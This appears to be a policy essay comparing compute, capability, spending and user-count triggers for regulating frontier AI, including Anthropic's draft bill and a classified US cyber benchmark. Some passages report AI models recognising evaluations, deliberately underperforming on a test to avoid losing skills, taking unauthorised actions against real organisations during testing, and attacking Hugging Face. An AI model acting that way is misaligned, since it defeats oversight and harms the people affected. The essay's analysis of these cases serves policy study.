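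Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). A single federal law would spare it from following several state laws. It also already does much of what the bill would require, so its rivals would have more to change. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) thinks the draft reads as though business interests had won. Anthropic also has reason to fear broad federal powers, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

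The choice of 10^25 is harder to explain as self-interest. If Anthropic's statement about the compute used for its 2026 models is accurate, the American threshold of 10^26 would exempt most of them from any duty that depends on a model's size, so a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have kept that threshold. The lower threshold does cover competitors with similarly efficient models, but only if they are rich enough to meet the financial tests.

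Safety advocates attacked the draft from the other side, mostly over its override of state law and the amount of harm that must be imminent before a court can block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has promised revisions. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to four main criticisms, none of which concerned the figure of 10^25, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi). He offered to reconsider the bill's "risk thresholds", but he meant the deaths and damage that count as catastrophic.

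## Would another trigger work better?

A law could impose duties based on a model's abilities, the company that makes it or its number of users, instead of its training compute. Each of these triggers raises the same questions as compute: can a developer know it before training and measure it cheaply, can an auditor check it, does it stay current, and which dangerous models does it miss?

We can compare the alternatives using an invented company that earns $60 million a year and spends $200 million a year on AI. It has 3,000 registered business customers in the EU, who use its models online without access to the weights. In 2027 it trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $40 million to $80 million in chip time by Clark's method. The model turns out to find software vulnerabilities about as well as the best models of much larger companies. Its training compute is four times the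 European threshold but less than half the American one.

### Testing what a model can do

Under a capability trigger, an authority chooses a dangerous ability, a test for it and a score above which duties apply. This trigger tracks risk more closely than the others because the test measures the ability itself. A model that exceeded that score would be covered however little compute its developer had used.

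The drawback is that nobody can test a model until training has produced one. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A developer can test copies saved during training or forecast from smaller models, but both methods are less certain than adding up a planned number of operations.

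The score also depends on how hard the tester tries. If a law set its threshold at 80% on the mathematics problems OpenAI gave o1, the model would be below it with one attempt per problem and above it with the best of 1,000. An attacker with more money or better tools than the tester may find abilities that the test missed, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Joe Needham and co-authors asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

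Recognizing a test can change a model's answers. In 2024, Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and let it read in a document that its developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50%. Its accuracy was 34%, compared with 99% when the document rewarded high scores. The experimenters planted the document, so the result doesn't show how often models do this unprompted. But a capability trigger would likewise impose restrictions after a high score.

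Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous property in a model brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. An authority could prevent this by making the tests compulsory, but it would then need another way to decide which models to test, which would probably mean using compute again or a list of companies.

Testing is expensive and can cause harm. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating their hacking skills. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, both of which can make a test more realistic.

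### The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409

The US government has been trying out a capability trigger, with no compute threshold, since President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, then decides whether each model qualifies.

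Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any authority to create a compulsory licence. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on would be covered. If it would be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

The White House met its August 1 deadline for the detailed framework but would not disclose the contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It had still not published the framework on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown which models the framework covers.

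People briefed on the framework described parts of it to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either of the last two conditions. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release. During the review, a company's own employees would have limited access to the model.

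The invented company couldn't tell before training whether its model would be covered. It might find out shortly before release if it volunteered the model, but it might be too small to be included, since Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. If the company published the weights, the framework wouldn't cover the model, even though anyone could then use it for hacking without supervision. Nolan points out that the same exclusion applies to the open models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

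A review this late also misses harm during development. One of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July was still unreleased, and a company may use a model internally for months before the model is ready to submit for review.

### Why the line is secret, and what secrecy costs

The government has a good security reason to classify the benchmark. Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. It also stops developers from training a model on the test questions, which would make the scores meaningless.

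However, a developer can't plan around a threshold it doesn't know. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a company should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model. The burden is heavier for open-source developers, who were largely left out of the White House briefings that large companies attended, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Nolan adds that customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

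Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards. These centres already hold security clearances and take no money from AI developers.

Reed, a columnist at Semafor, doubts that the government is hiding much, because methods for judging these models are still at an early stage. If he is right, publishing the framework would reveal little to an adversary but also give developers little certainty.

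De Mooy's compromise is modeled on export controls. For decades, the government has published the technical limits that determine which products need review, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping secret how it assesses them. It could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that concern it, along with a compute figure as a first screen, and classify only the test. This seems right, because the security argument justifies hiding the test questions but not which abilities are tested.

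The framework may be less voluntary than it looks. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models and forced the company to suspend them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats these episodes as evidence that companies can't safely refuse. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its inference is reasonable. If the government can informally stop a company's release, the company needs to know where the threshold is at least as much as it would under a statute.

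### Regulating the company

A company-based trigger depends on the developer's finances. California already uses revenue to decide which developers must meet its heavier requirements, but only after a model has passed the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company itself the trigger. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

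A company knows its budget before a training run begins, and accountants can check what it spent. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a threshold based on company spending to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. They count only five to ten American developers at the frontier, few enough for a small authority to know well.

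Their more important argument is that danger can come from how a developer behaves, not just from the properties of a single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. If a company has a skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them, the risk depends on whether the company lets the two work together.

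Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

This approach has a clear advantage when danger arises before release. A $1 billion trigger would have covered OpenAI when its models attacked Hugging Face, without anyone needing to know how much compute the models took to train. The company's duties could have included securing its test environments. The trigger alone would not have required an incident report, because that depends on how the law defines an incident.

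Part of this advantage comes from the duties a law imposes rather than from what triggers them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could use a model's properties to select companies and then regulate all their risky activities. California partly does this once a rich developer has trained one model above 10^26 operations. A company trigger adds the most when all of a large developer's models are below the compute threshold.

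Spending is also hard to define. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Much of that earlier work would count under the sample text, but a company could still dispute how to count shared staff, or claim that a general system was not the "express or foreseeable aim" of some research. Similar disputes arise over compute, though auditors have more practice with budgets.

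This trigger would miss a capable developer with little money. The invented company spends a fifth of the $1 billion, so it would have no obligations. Ball and Ramakrishnan see exempting small companies as an advantage, and in most cases it is. But as training becomes more efficient, a company will be able to match today's leading models while spending far less than the trigger.

A trigger based on spending or revenue could miss a state-backed laboratory. If a ministry supplies the laboratory's chips, electricity and staff, its accounts may show almost no spending and no revenue. A law could count the market value of this help, but a foreign government is unlikely to let regulators see the accounts.

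The simplest company trigger is a list of names. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 applies to the six companies that signed it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on December 3, they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A list requires no measurement, and every company knows whether it is on it, but it misses new companies until someone adds them.

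### Counting users and business customers

The EU's Digital Services Act already uses reach as a trigger, putting extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For AI models, the AI Act's Annex XIII treats 10,000 registered business users as a sign of high market impact.

Reach is a good measure of harm that grows with each additional user. Suppose a fault causes a loss of $1,000 for one in every 100,000 users. The expected damage is $1,000 if the model has 100,000 users and $1 million if the same model has 100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people rely on. An attacker could hide instructions on web pages and turn the system against many of its users at once, even if the model couldn't cause a catastrophe by itself.

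Dependence on one supplier also grows as its models gain customers. De Mooy notes that when Anthropic had to suspend its models, every customer that had built on them discovered that a government decision could shut off an essential service without warning. A regulator concerned with such failures would learn more from customer numbers than from training compute.

The number of users is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, because one skilled attacker may be enough to cause harm. An unreleased model has no outside users. The invented company, with 3,000 European business customers, would fall well below 10,000 however good its model was at hacking.

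A developer can't know before training how many people will use its model. Once it has paying customers, it can count users easily, and an auditor can check the count against bills and login records. The count becomes less reliable when people use the model through another company's app. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can count the users, because anyone can run a copy in private.

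| Test | Training compute | Capability | Company spending | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training? | Yes, from the plan | Only as a forecast | Yes, from the budget | No |
| Cheap to measure? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, except for open models |
| Can others check it? | Partly, from records | Yes, with access and skilled testers | Yes, from audited accounts | Mostly, from customer records |
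| What keeps it current? | Regular changes to the number | New tests as abilities and methods change | Occasional changes to the amount | Occasional changes to the number |
| What does it miss? | Efficient models | Abilities that the test fails to reveal | Small and state-backed developers | Unreleased models, and misuse by a few people |

### Combining triggers with "and" or "or"

Lawmakers can combine triggers. Each added condition can only narrow the law if a developer must meet all of them, and can only widen it if meeting any one is enough.

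Suppose two triggers each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly cover 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Either trigger alone | 20% | 10% |
| Both required ("and") | 1 − 0.8² = 36% | 0.1² = 1% |
| One is enough ("or") | 0.2² = 4% | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |

In practice, the errors of different triggers are rarely independent. Compute and research spending both depend on how much money a developer has, so a small, efficient developer can fall below both thresholds. Requiring registration when either threshold is met therefore adds less protection than the table suggests. A capability test has different errors from a compute threshold, so it is more useful than research spending as a second trigger.

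Most American proposals, including Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act's register, protect small companies by covering only developers that meet financial tests as well as a compute threshold. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered a model if it took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, or if its developer had distilled it from such a model. The invented model would have been covered only if it had been distilled from a larger model that met both conditions.

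The next table applies single and combined rules to the invented model. Some of the combinations are hypothetical.

| Rule | Does it cover the invented model? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Yes | Notification before training |
| More than 10^26 operations (California and New York) | No | |
| Classified cyber benchmark (Executive Order 14409) | Perhaps, if the company volunteers | Shortly before release |
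| More than $1 billion in AI spending (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | No | |
| At least 10,000 EU business users | No | Later, if sales grow |
| 10^25 FLOP and $1 billion in spending | No | |
| 10^26 FLOP or $1 billion in spending | No | |
| 10^25 FLOP or $1 billion in spending | Yes | Before training |
| 10^26 FLOP or a high score on a compulsory cyber test | Yes, if the test reveals the skills | After training |
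| 10^25 FLOP to register, then a cyber test for heavier duties | Yes for registration; heavier duties if the test reveals the skills | Before training, then after it |

Requiring registration at either 10^26 FLOP or a high test score would cover the model without lowering the compute threshold, but only if somebody tests models below 10^26 FLOP. The law would have to require every small developer to run those tests. Under the two-stage rule in the last row, the authority already knows about the model and can ask for the test at the right time.

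Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation, while De Mooy wants officials to consider a model's abilities, reach, method of release and changes after training, as well as compute. A two-stage rule can address much of both concerns. Developers check a published numerical threshold to see whether they have to file, and officials use judgement only to decide what else those developers must do.

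That arrangement would still require a lot of testing. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 40 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2027, and the authority would need to test each one or have a sound reason to skip it. It could start with short tests and reserve the expensive ones for models that did well, but short tests are the most likely to miss the invented model's skills.
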